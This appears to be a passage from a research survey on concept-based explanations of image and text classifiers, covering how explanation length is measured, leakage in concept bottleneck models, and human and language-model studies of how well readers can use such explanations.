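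For ordinary networks, proofs are still slow and the resulting sets are large. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for pixels that guarantee an image's class however the other pixels vary within a small range. They merge neurons that behave alike and keep track of the possible error, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the average time for an image of a handwritten digit from 208 to 122 seconds, but a traffic sign still took almost three hours. When they limited the search to 100 seconds per digit, the sets averaged 204 pixels. Two popular sampling methods were usually much faster, but at most 25% of their sets were sufficient on each of the three datasets.

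The guarantee holds but is hard to use, because a set of 204 pixels means little to a reader. It also covers only small changes in pixel values, so it doesn't show what would happen if a whole object were missing.

### Training a model to use small concept sets

Training a model to produce small sets also avoids the search. The networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* output a prediction and a selection of features, then run again with the other features masked. Training penalises them if the prediction changes or if they select too many features. This encourages sufficiency but does not prove that a selected set is sufficient.

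*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to concepts, using a game between three networks. Merlin receives all of an image's concept scores and selects a fixed number of them to help Arthur, the verifier, identify the class. Morgana selects the same number to mislead Arthur. Arthur receives one selection, with no indication of which network made it, and either predicts a class or abstains. After training, only Merlin and Arthur are kept, and Merlin's selection is the explanation.

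Morgana's role is to stop the other two from developing a code. Without her, Merlin could select "wall" whenever the image shows a zebra, and Arthur could learn that "wall" means "zebra". The selection would then work like the highlights that encode a text classifier's decision. Morgana can exploit such a code by selecting "wall" for a picture of a horse, so Arthur learns not to rely on the code.

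Turan and colleagues report two measures:

completeness = P(Arthur names the true class from Merlin's selection)

soundness = P(Arthur names the true class or declines, given Morgana's selection)

Completeness here is just accuracy, unlike in research on circuits or in the work of Yeh and colleagues. With 32 concepts per photograph, the results were:

| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | Linear bottleneck model accuracy | Neural Concept Verifier completeness | Neural Concept Verifier soundness |
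|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 81.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 68.6% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 65.8% | 58.8% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The accuracy is impressive for a model that receives 32 concepts at a time, especially on COCOLogic. Some of the gain over the bottleneck model may come from the concept scores, since the verifier selects from CLIP's full list of similarities while the bottleneck model uses SpLiCE's sparse weights.

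High soundness is less impressive, because Arthur can achieve it by declining to answer. A pixel-based version of the game reached 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100 with only 15.3% completeness. Soundness was also measured only against the Morgana that Turan and colleagues trained, and a better adversary might find misleading selections that this one missed.

The theory behind the game does offer a guarantee. For a given class, call Merlin's precision the probability that another image that matches his selected concepts agrees with the original on whether it belongs to the class. The information that the selection carries about the class is then at least

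H(class) − H_b(precision)

where H(class) is the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class and H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If half of all images belong to the class and precision is 0.95, this is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

Small error rates for Arthur imply high precision, but only under assumptions about how features correlate across classes and how capable Morgana is compared with Merlin. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally estimate these quantities from data. Precision is also hard to measure with CLIP's continuous scores, because two images almost never have exactly the same scores. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theory as motivation and do not calculate the guarantee in their experiments.

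Arthur receives 32 continuous scores, whose exact values may carry information beyond the concepts' names, as in any bottleneck model with leakage. The number of concepts is also fixed in advance, at 12 for pictures of simple shapes and 32 for photographs, so a selection may include many that Arthur doesn't need. Dropping concepts one at a time for as long as Arthur's answer stays the same would show how many he needs.

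## How the length of an explanation is measured and limited

The length of a minimal sufficient or necessary set is simply the number of concepts in it. Length is harder to define for explanations that give every concept a number, because dozens of concepts may each contribute a little. Researchers use "conciseness" for at least four quantities:

- the size of the vocabulary
- the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class
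- the number of concepts that contribute noticeably to one decision
- the number of concepts that the reader sees

Different measures of an explanation's length can give widely different results for the same model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck model that chooses among seven diagnoses for photographs of skin lesions. The model has 73 concepts, and 47 of them have a non-zero weight for at least one diagnosis. On average, about five concepts make up 95% of the total contribution to a diagnosis. For one picture of a melanoma, the display lists five concepts by name and sums the contributions of the other 68 in a single line.

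### NEC, NCC and the Gini index

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), which counts the non-zero weights in a model's final layer and averages over classes:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵣ Σₖ 1[Wₖᵣ ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, Wₖᵣ is the weight of concept k for class r, and the bracket is 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. To reach a target NEC, they train the final layer with a penalty on its weights, adjust the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, and set the smallest remaining weights to zero.

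De Santis and colleagues count contributions instead of weights. The contribution of concept k to class r for one image is the size of its score times its weight, uₖᵣ = |score × weight|, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. We sort the contributions from largest to smallest and add them up until they reach a share τ of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the number of concepts this takes, averaged over all images and all classes:

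NCC = average of min{κ : the κ largest contributions add up to at least τ × the total}

They use τ = 0.95. With τ = 1, NCC equals NEC, as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, describes how unevenly importance is distributed. For n importances sorted from smallest to largest, x₁ to xₙ, the standard formula is

G = 2 Σ i xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

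It is 0 if all the concepts are equally important and 1 − 1/n if only one matters.

Suppose five concepts have non-zero weights for a class, and their contributions to one decision are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, for this class | five non-zero weights | 5 |
| NCC, τ = 0.95 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 is too little, and adding 0.06 gives 0.96 | 4 |
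| NCC, τ = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 3 |
| Gini index | 2 × 4.16 / 5 − 6/5 | 0.464 |

The Gini index doesn't really measure length, since two equally important concepts and a hundred equally important ones both score 0. Adding 20 concepts with no importance to the vocabulary would also raise the index from 0.464 to 0.893 without changing the explanation. Bhusal and colleagues use the index to measure the simplicity of FACE's explanations. Their comparison between methods is fair because each method uses 25 concepts, and FACE scores 0.895 on ImageNet, compared with 0.835 for CRAFT and 0.537 for ICE. But they also found that the index rises as FACE extracts more concepts, and they interpret this as a gain in sparsity. Some of that rise may come only from adding concepts of little importance.

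### Why NEC is strict on models with few classes

If each class may use five concepts on average, a model with three classes can use at most 15 concepts, while a model with 1,000 classes can use thousands. De Santis and colleagues object that the number of classes is a poor reason to restrict the vocabulary, because the pictures in a class can vary even if the model has few classes. ImageNet's "pineapple" class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field. A model may need different concepts for these two kinds of picture, but only a few for any one picture. NEC counts all of these concepts, while NCC counts only those that contribute to the prediction for a given picture.

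The skin-lesion model fits this argument. With seven classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts, and the trained model used 29. At an NCC of 5, it used 47, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.8%. The gain was only about one point on ImageNet and on the bird photographs of CUB, which have many more classes. But accuracy should rise somewhat on every dataset, because an NCC of 5 is a looser limit that ignores the last 5% of the contributions.

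A weakness of NCC is that it averages over every class, so for a bird photograph it includes the contributions to each of the 199 species that the model rejected. The predicted species could need many more than five concepts without changing the average much. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can calculate NCC for the predicted class alone, which seems better if readers will see only the explanation for that class.

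### How random concepts recover the output

The number of concepts also affects faithfulness. Enough random directions determine a representation completely, so a model with many concepts can be accurate even if their names have nothing to do with the task.

In the St Bernard example, the representation was (2, 3), the class weights were (4, 0.1), and the logit was 8.3. Suppose we replace "dog's head" and "grass" with two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and call them "pizza" and "parliament". The picture scores 5 for pizza and −1 for parliament. A final layer with weights 2.05 and 1.95 then gives the same logit, 2.05 × 5 + 1.95 × (−1) = 8.3, and these two weights reproduce the original logit for every other picture too.

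Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let d be the number of entries in the representation, k the number of random concepts, and w the weights of the classifier we want to imitate. If k is at least d, a linear layer on the random scores can reproduce that classifier exactly. If k is smaller, it can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the random directions. On average, this part contains a share k/d of the squared length of w. The expected squared error is therefore at most

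λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With 512 entries and 256 random concepts, the bound is half of what it is with almost none.

In practice, far fewer concepts can be enough. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) generated phrases of one to five random dictionary words and used CLIP to score pictures of ten kinds of object against each phrase. A linear classifier using all 512 entries of CLIP's representation was right about 95% of the time. The paper compared a standard "flat" model, whose final layer uses all the phrases, with a tree that first separates animals from vehicles and then makes narrower distinctions. Each split in the tree has its own share of the phrases.

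| Random phrases in total | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The flat model reached almost 90% with an eighth of the concepts the theorem requires for exact recovery. Choosing the right class is easier than reproducing every logit, and pictures of ten kinds of object probably differ mainly along a few directions.

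Real concepts add little accuracy under these conditions. A flat model was 90.9% accurate with 60 concepts that a language model had written for the task, and 89.2% accurate with 60 random phrases. Wang and Paschke report the relative gain, (real − random) / random, which is 1.9% for the flat model and 19.8% for the tree. The two models are almost equally accurate with real concepts (91.6% for the tree), so the tree's gain is larger because it does worse with random phrases. This suggests that the tree relies more on what its concepts mean, but it still reaches 76.5% with random phrases on a task where guessing would give 10%. It also loses most of its resistance to random phrases when each question gets as many phrases as the flat model has in total.

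### Limiting the number of concepts

If a class may use only a few concepts, the final layer can no longer rebuild the whole representation. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by comparing untrained random directions with two bottleneck models. LF-CBM aligns its concept scores with CLIP's, and their own VLG-CBM learns concepts from the labels of an object detector. Each cell gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, then the average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30:

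| Images and underlying network | Random directions | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), CLIP | 67.6%, 77.5% | 84.1%, 85.4% | 88.6%, 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0%, 39.6% | 52.9%, 62.2% | 59.7%, 62.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4%, 40.1% | 31.4%, 52.7% | 60.4%, 66.0% |
| CUB, network trained on birds | 68.9%, 73.4% | 53.5%, 69.1% | 75.8%, 75.8% |

The limit works as intended in the first three rows, where random directions lose much more accuracy than VLG-CBM does when only five concepts per class are allowed. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at an NEC of 5 is a good measure of the meaningful information in the concepts.

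The last row weakens that conclusion. With a network already trained to identify birds, random directions reach 68.9% accuracy at an NEC of 5, well above LF-CBM's named concepts. Such a network probably arranges its representations by species, and the final layer can use the five most useful of 512 random directions for each species. A model can therefore reach high accuracy with five concepts per class even if those concepts have no meaning.

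VLG-CBM's results have a different weakness. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the object detector looks for those concepts only in pictures of that class. De Santis and colleagues point out that learning a concept labelled this way is nearly the same as learning the class. To test this, they replaced every concept with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza" and repeated the procedure. VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of a model without a bottleneck, with an NCC of only about 1.5. When the detector looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and nonsense concepts, and longer explanations again gave higher accuracy than short ones.

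This changes how we should interpret VLG-CBM's row for the bird-trained network, where accuracy is the same at an NEC of 5 as on average. Srivastava and colleagues regard this stability as a strength, but we would also expect it if each concept were a disguised class label. Their control used random directions, which involve no labels, so it could not detect this. A better control is to put nonsense words through the same labelling and training as the real concepts.

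De Santis and colleagues' own model passes that test only for short explanations. On CUB, it was more accurate with real concepts than with nonsense words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either at 10 and above. They acknowledge that limiting NCC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### What a short explanation leaves out

The simplest way to shorten an explanation is to show only the top few concepts, but this can leave out most of what determined the output. LaBo is a bottleneck model with a long list of concepts written by a language model. For one bird photograph, its five largest contributions were 0.02 each, and the others added up to 41.25. The top five concepts, such as "beautiful bird with a brightly colored plumage", made up about 0.2% of the total.

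Srivastava and colleagues tested how often such omissions matter by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and rerunning the models on CUB. The predicted species changed for 81.4% of images with LaBo and 49.2% with LF-CBM, but for only 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which they had already trained to an NEC of 5. The test may overstate the harm of a top-five display, because the concepts with the largest weights do not always contribute most to the prediction for a particular image. Still, the results are good evidence that training a model to use few concepts is safer than hiding most of them afterwards.

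A low NCC doesn't rule out the problem either. Suppose the absolute contributions to "zebra" and to "horse" each sum to 10, and the listed concepts cover 95% of each total. The omitted concepts can then raise or lower each class's score by up to 0.5. If the listed concepts put "zebra" ahead by 0.3, the omitted ones could still put "horse" ahead. Only a sufficiency test would show whether the short list is enough.

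Using broad concepts can also make an explanation short. In De Santis and colleagues' explanation of the melanoma, the top concept contributes 5.0 and the next largest only 1.03. The top concept is "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". All three measures count this as one concept, but it combines colour, shape, borders and variation, so a doctor couldn't tell which of these the model had detected. For the same picture, the top concept of a version of VLG-CBM was "cancer", which is shorter but mostly repeats the diagnosis.

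Broad concepts can also make a model less accurate. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-weight model for naming and labelling concepts, the names became more generic, and they had to merge more of them as near-duplicates. The ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 to 1,768 concepts, and accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. The new labels were also harder for the bottleneck model to learn, so the generic names were probably only part of the cause.

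Limiting the whole vocabulary reduces accuracy even more. LM4CV, another model in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, connects every concept to every class, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total. With five concepts and CLIP, it identified 3.6% of the birds correctly, far below the accuracy of random directions with a larger vocabulary.

A large vocabulary also has drawbacks. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained text classifiers with 10 to 50 concepts, which the models discovered without labels. Accuracy hardly changed, but above 20 concepts, a smaller share had a recognisable meaning and more were redundant.

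### Reporting a curve

The results depend so much on length that reporting a single figure can mislead readers about which model is better. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues compared LF-CBM with DN-CBM, which uses SAE features of CLIP as its concepts. LF-CBM was ahead by 62.2% to 60.2% at an NCC of 5, but DN-CBM was ahead by 70.0% to 69.1% on average over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

An average over lengths is a poor substitute for the whole curve. Five of the six levels in this average allow ten or more concepts, and in that range real concepts and nonsense words were about equally accurate on CUB. The average therefore gives most weight to the lengths at which accuracy is least informative about the concepts.

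Plotting the results at every length, and stating which of the four quantities is on the horizontal axis, would be more informative. For an explanation of an existing model, the vertical axis should show a measure of faithfulness, as in Kumar and Ahuja's curves for SURF. Bhusal and colleagues plotted insertion and deletion scores against the number of concepts FACE extracts. On ImageNet and COCO, both scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off, which is a good reason to stop at about 25.

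For a bottleneck model, the concepts determine the output by design, so the plot should instead show accuracy for three cases: with real concepts, with nonsense concepts from the same training procedure, and for a model without a bottleneck. The gap between the first two curves shows how much the meaning of the concepts adds to accuracy at each length, and the gap between the first and third shows how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

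Comparing accuracy at even a few NEC values can reveal a difference that a single comparison misses. Wang and Paschke compared their tree with PCBM, a flat model whose concepts come from a public database of common knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with no penalty on the number of weights, PCBM was 91.4% accurate at an NEC of 57 and the tree was 91.7% accurate at an NEC of 7. When they limited both to an NEC of 5, PCBM fell to 85.9% and the tree only to 90.7%. At an NEC of 3, PCBM was 84.4% accurate and the tree was 90.6% accurate.

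## How many concepts human readers can use

Measures such as NEC and NCC give the length of an explanation, but not the length people can cope with. To find that out, researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer, whether they recognise the concepts, and whether they can predict what the model will do. The answers can differ, because someone may like a short explanation and recognise every concept in it but still be unable to predict how the model will classify the next photograph.

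Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at all three, using explanations of a scene classifier like the one that listed 37 concepts for "bedroom".

### Checking 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The study's 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On average, they rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. A comparison group saw only sets of ten photographs that the model had assigned to a given class. The others each saw one kind of explanation, which used 8, 16 or 32 concepts.

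For the groups with concepts, the task had four steps:

1. The participant sees a photograph of a place, such as a shop or a hotel room, and a list of concepts.
2. They mark each concept as present or absent.
3. The interface adds up the coefficients of the marked concepts and displays a score for each of four classes.
4. They choose the class they think the model predicted.

The classifier distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered participants only four so that any difficulty would come from the explanation and not the number of classes. They also chose photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's predicted class the highest score.

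| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% ± 27.7% | 64.8% ± 23.9% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% ± 28.5% | 63.2% ± 26.9% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% ± 24.9% | 63.6% ± 22.2% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% ± 30.2% |

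The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. "Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants marked as present. With 32 concepts, they missed more than two in five. They also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds compared with 2.2 seconds for the shortest list, so they may have been checking less carefully. This group saw five photographs, while everyone else saw ten, because the full set made the study too long and overwhelming. With ten, recognition might have dropped further.

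Yet participants' accuracy in predicting the model's output hardly changed with the number of concepts. A longer list has more terms in its sum, so each missed concept probably matters less. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the groups shown concepts beat those shown example photographs by less than 5 percentage points. With groups this small and results this spread out, that difference could easily be due to chance.

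The prediction figures for the concept groups also make the explanations look better than they are. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the class with the highest score given the concepts each participant had marked, rather than the participant's own answer in step 4. The figures therefore measure how often mistakes in recognizing concepts changed the result when a computer did the arithmetic. Someone reading a printed explanation would have to add up 32 coefficients themselves.

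### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed the "correctness" of each, meaning the share of the model's predictions for which the explanation scores the predicted class highest, so participants had to weigh correctness against length. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", another chose 32 because it was the most correct of the options they were considering, and a third chose 16 because the gain beyond that seemed small.

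Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, mainly because 94% of people chose 32 or fewer and because recognition fell as the number of concepts grew. But nobody was tested on recognising 64 concepts, and predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8. The limit of 32 is therefore the
longest option that more than a few people wanted, and performance did not collapse there. The case for a limit of 16 is almost as strong, since 73% chose 16 or fewer. The choices also depended on the gain in correctness shown in the bar charts, and more people would presumably have accepted 64 concepts if that gain had been larger.

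This number is hard to apply to other tasks because the participants had to find every concept themselves. Pictures of rooms and shops contain dozens of small objects, and it takes time to find a sconce or a light switch. Many explanations already list the concepts the model detected, so readers only have to interpret them, as when a loan applicant reads "short credit history". With a skin lesion, however, a layperson may be unable to check even one concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect people to recognize concepts about equally well whatever their experience of machine learning. That seems right, but knowledge of the subject surely matters. They expect preferences to vary more, since a developer looking for faults might accept a much longer list if it is more correct.

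The limit may be far lower when readers also have to do the calculation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of models that estimate property values, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

Good evidence shows that people prefer short explanations. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, recruited 130 people to compare explanations of why a program had scheduled two meetings at particular times. An explanation's length was the number of attendees whose preferences it cited. Of those who compared lengths of two and three, 64.1% found the shorter one easier to understand, as did 81.0% of those who compared lengths of two and four.

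This is evidence only about preference, because the study did not measure whether the shorter explanations improved people's understanding. Shortening an explanation also loses less in scheduling than in classification. In Rachmut and colleagues' system, an explanation is valid once the costs it lists are enough to show that the alternative schedule is no better, so any further reasons are redundant. By contrast, dropping concepts from a classifier's explanation often leaves out part of what determined the output.

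### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output. In the training phase of a typical experiment, participants see inputs, the model's outputs and the explanations. In the test phase, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs. A control group sees the same inputs and outputs but no explanations. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the effect of the explanations.

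Experimenters often withhold explanations in the test phase because they can reveal the answer. If the explanation for a new photograph lists "black and white stripes", a reader can guess "zebra" without having learned anything about the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues left the explanation on the screen throughout, so their study tests whether people can apply an explanation, not whether they learn from it.

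Experimenters can also mistake a person's knowledge of the task for knowledge of the model. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of animal photographs correctly. Someone who ignores the explanations and names each animal correctly will predict 90% of the classifier's outputs. If the experimenter instead picks test photographs so that the classifier mislabels half of them, the same person will predict only 50%.

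*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output after a change to that input. For the zebra classifier, a counterfactual question might be whether the output will stay the same if the mane is removed. A reader who knows only that the mane is "important" could easily get this wrong, because the hooves can replace the mane.

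Arora and colleagues chose the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, where prior knowledge is of little use. People get this right about 60% of the time, while the study's two models did so almost 90% of the time. None of the explanations, which highlighted words, clearly helped people predict either model's outputs. With the simpler model, participants who had seen its word weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% in the control group.

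The weights were more useful when participants edited reviews to make the model less confident. Participants who could see the weights reversed the model's prediction for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. After the weights were removed, the rates were 16.0% for those who had seen them and 15.0% for the control group, though edits by the first group still lowered the model's confidence by more (8.9 points against 5.9). Participants could evidently use the weights while they were visible but retained little afterwards. A study that withholds explanations during testing may therefore underestimate how useful they are to readers who would normally have them available.

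### ConSim: language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are too expensive for comparing dozens of methods, so Poché and colleagues replaced the readers with language models in ConSim. The models they explained were text classifiers, which identified people's occupations from short biographies, the sentiment of film reviews, or the emotion in tweets. The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, received a prompt in three parts:

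- **Initial phase:** a description of the task and, in some versions, the most important concepts for each class.
- **Learning phase:** example texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered for each text. Some prompts omitted this phase.
- **Evaluation phase:** new texts without explanations, for which the simulator had to predict the classifier's outputs.

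Each concept appeared either as the words that activate it most or as a short label from another language model, with its importance rounded to one of four levels. Of the two baselines, NoExplanation used the same prompt without concepts. NoProjection treated single entries of the classifier's representation as concepts, to test whether extracting concepts improves on the raw representation.

Poché and colleagues tried vocabularies of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts, and the best size was often very large. The simulator didn't necessarily use the whole vocabulary, because a filter removed every concept whose normalised importance was below 0.05 for all classes, and each text's explanation left out concepts below 0.05 for that text. The results suggest that selecting from a large vocabulary helps, but they don't show how long the displayed list can be.

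To rank the extraction methods, they compared each pair under identical conditions and counted which one led to better predictions more often. Over 24,560 experimental settings, the order was:

| Rank | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative factorisation |
| 2 (tied) | Sparse autoencoder |
| 2 (tied) | Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions |
| 4 | NoProjection |
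| 5 | NoExplanation |
| 6 | Principal component analysis (PCA) |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition (SVD), a factorisation closely related to PCA |

By this measure, concepts from PCA and SVD were worse than no explanation. Non-negative factorisation works only if the representation has no negative entries, so Poché and colleagues could use it only on the two of their five classifiers that they had trained to meet this condition. Lists of activating words generally did better than the labels. A smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models as simulators produced a similar ranking.

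The explanations made a clear difference only when Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". When the real names were visible, GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts without using the concepts.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Language models are cheaper to use than human participants. The GPT-4o-mini experiments cost about $7, while Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 to compare four kinds of explanation. Rankings were also fairly stable across simulators, and Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which conclusions from language models tended to agree with those from people. Their own results also agree in part with human results, since the people in Zhang and colleagues' study did far better with concepts from non-negative factorisation than with those from PCA. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with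 Varied Explanations* (2026) goes further and trains a simulator with the same architecture as the explained model, then uses its accuracy to estimate how useful explanations are to people. That seems a risky substitute for testing people, because such a simulator might learn from patterns that no person would notice.

The main evidence against this comes from *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as ConSim. It broadly reproduced the ranking but found that simulators can do well without using the explanations. On several datasets, a simulator that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because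 the same texts mislead both.

The content of the concepts also mattered little when the class names were visible. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's included "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators were less able to do the task without them.

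Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut, but a simulator that works out what Class_0 stands for can still classify the texts itself. Poché and colleagues built a deliberately uninformative explanation in which each concept is a class, so that the concept for Class_0 is "surgeon". It beat every real method because it let the simulator do this. Kumar and Ahuja's "perfect" explanation, with one concept per class, has much the same defect. ConSim may therefore rank some methods higher partly because their concepts give away the classes. Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in future tests, along with more of the classifier's errors and tasks that language models can't easily solve. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger simulator might use explanations better or need them even less.

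*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people with language models. Both predicted how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, given its answer to a related question, first without and then with its written explanation. The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Explanations also helped language models far more than people. Across three explained models, they raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predicting model and about 15 for a stronger one. The 28 people, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained 2 points. Some of this gap may arise because the language models could apparently decline to predict, while people had to guess.

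Language models are a reasonable way to screen out poor methods before a study with people. They are much less suited to finding out how many concepts a person can use, because they don't have the limits of memory and patience that make long lists hard for people.

### Clarity and what readers trust

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single score for concept bottleneck models and compare it with people's judgments. It combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

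- **Sparsity:** the share of the vocabulary that the model treats as absent from an image.
- **Precision:** the share of the concepts it treats as present that annotators also marked as present.
- **Accuracy:** the share of images it classifies correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean,

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

which is low if any of the three is low. On the bird photographs of CUB, for example, two of their models had accuracies of 0.775 and 0.764 and sparsities of 0.966 and 0.956. But precision was 0.538 for one and only 0.183 for the other, so their Clarity scores were 0.72 and 0.38. The second model identifies birds almost as well, but more than four in five of the concepts in its explanations are wrong according to the annotators.

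However, Clarity changes little with the number of concepts an explanation uses. With a vocabulary of 312 concepts, using 10 gives a sparsity of 0.97 and using 32 gives 0.90. If nothing else changed, going from 10 to 32 would lower the first model's Clarity only from 0.72 to 0.70, although Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people have much more trouble with 32 concepts than with 8.

For the human study, 50 participants each judged 30 images. They saw the concepts that a model had treated as present, with each one's contribution in green if it supported the classification and red if it opposed it. From these alone, they rated whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos call a model's average rating "trust" and report its correlation with each measure:

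| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

They conclude that Clarity matches human trust better than its components do. Their p-values imply that they compared only eight models, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.97 from one of 0.94. Leaving sparsity out of the formula also did not change the correlation.

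A bigger problem is that trust, as they define it, does not depend on whether the participants were right. Someone who rated every classification "almost sure it's right" would produce the maximum trust. Panousis and Marcos argue that people can't reliably judge whether a low-Clarity model is correct. Testing this would require comparing each rating with the model's actual result, which an average rating does not do. If anything, people put more trust in the less accurate models, though with eight models that may be chance. The simplest interpretation is that people trust an explanation when it is plausible, meaning that its concepts match what they know or can see.

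### Confidence without better predictions

A short, plausible but unfaithful explanation could therefore make readers more confident without helping them predict the model's behavior. In Hong and Roth's study, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance given that there were about 700 predictions. The rise in confidence was clearly out of proportion to any gain in accuracy, though some of it may have come from considering the same question a second time.

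The participants' comments help explain this. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned free or reduced-price school lunch programmes for eligible students, which helped a participant predict the answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were harmful when a convincing detail was irrelevant to the new answer, and some people then abandoned a correct prediction. One participant read that delivering mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would describe police officers as dangerous.

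These were written explanations rather than lists of concepts, but the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were similarly overconfident about PCA's concepts.

Neither study shows what happens when an explanation is known to be unfaithful. Hong and Roth did not test whether GPT-4's explanations were faithful, and Zhang and colleagues tested recognition. In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5's explanations never mentioned gender. A reader who believed them would probably be confident that swapping the applicants' genders would not change the model's choice, and would usually be wrong. A direct test would give people faithful and unfaithful explanations of equal length and plausibility, then measure their confidence and accuracy in predicting the model's choices on altered inputs like this one.
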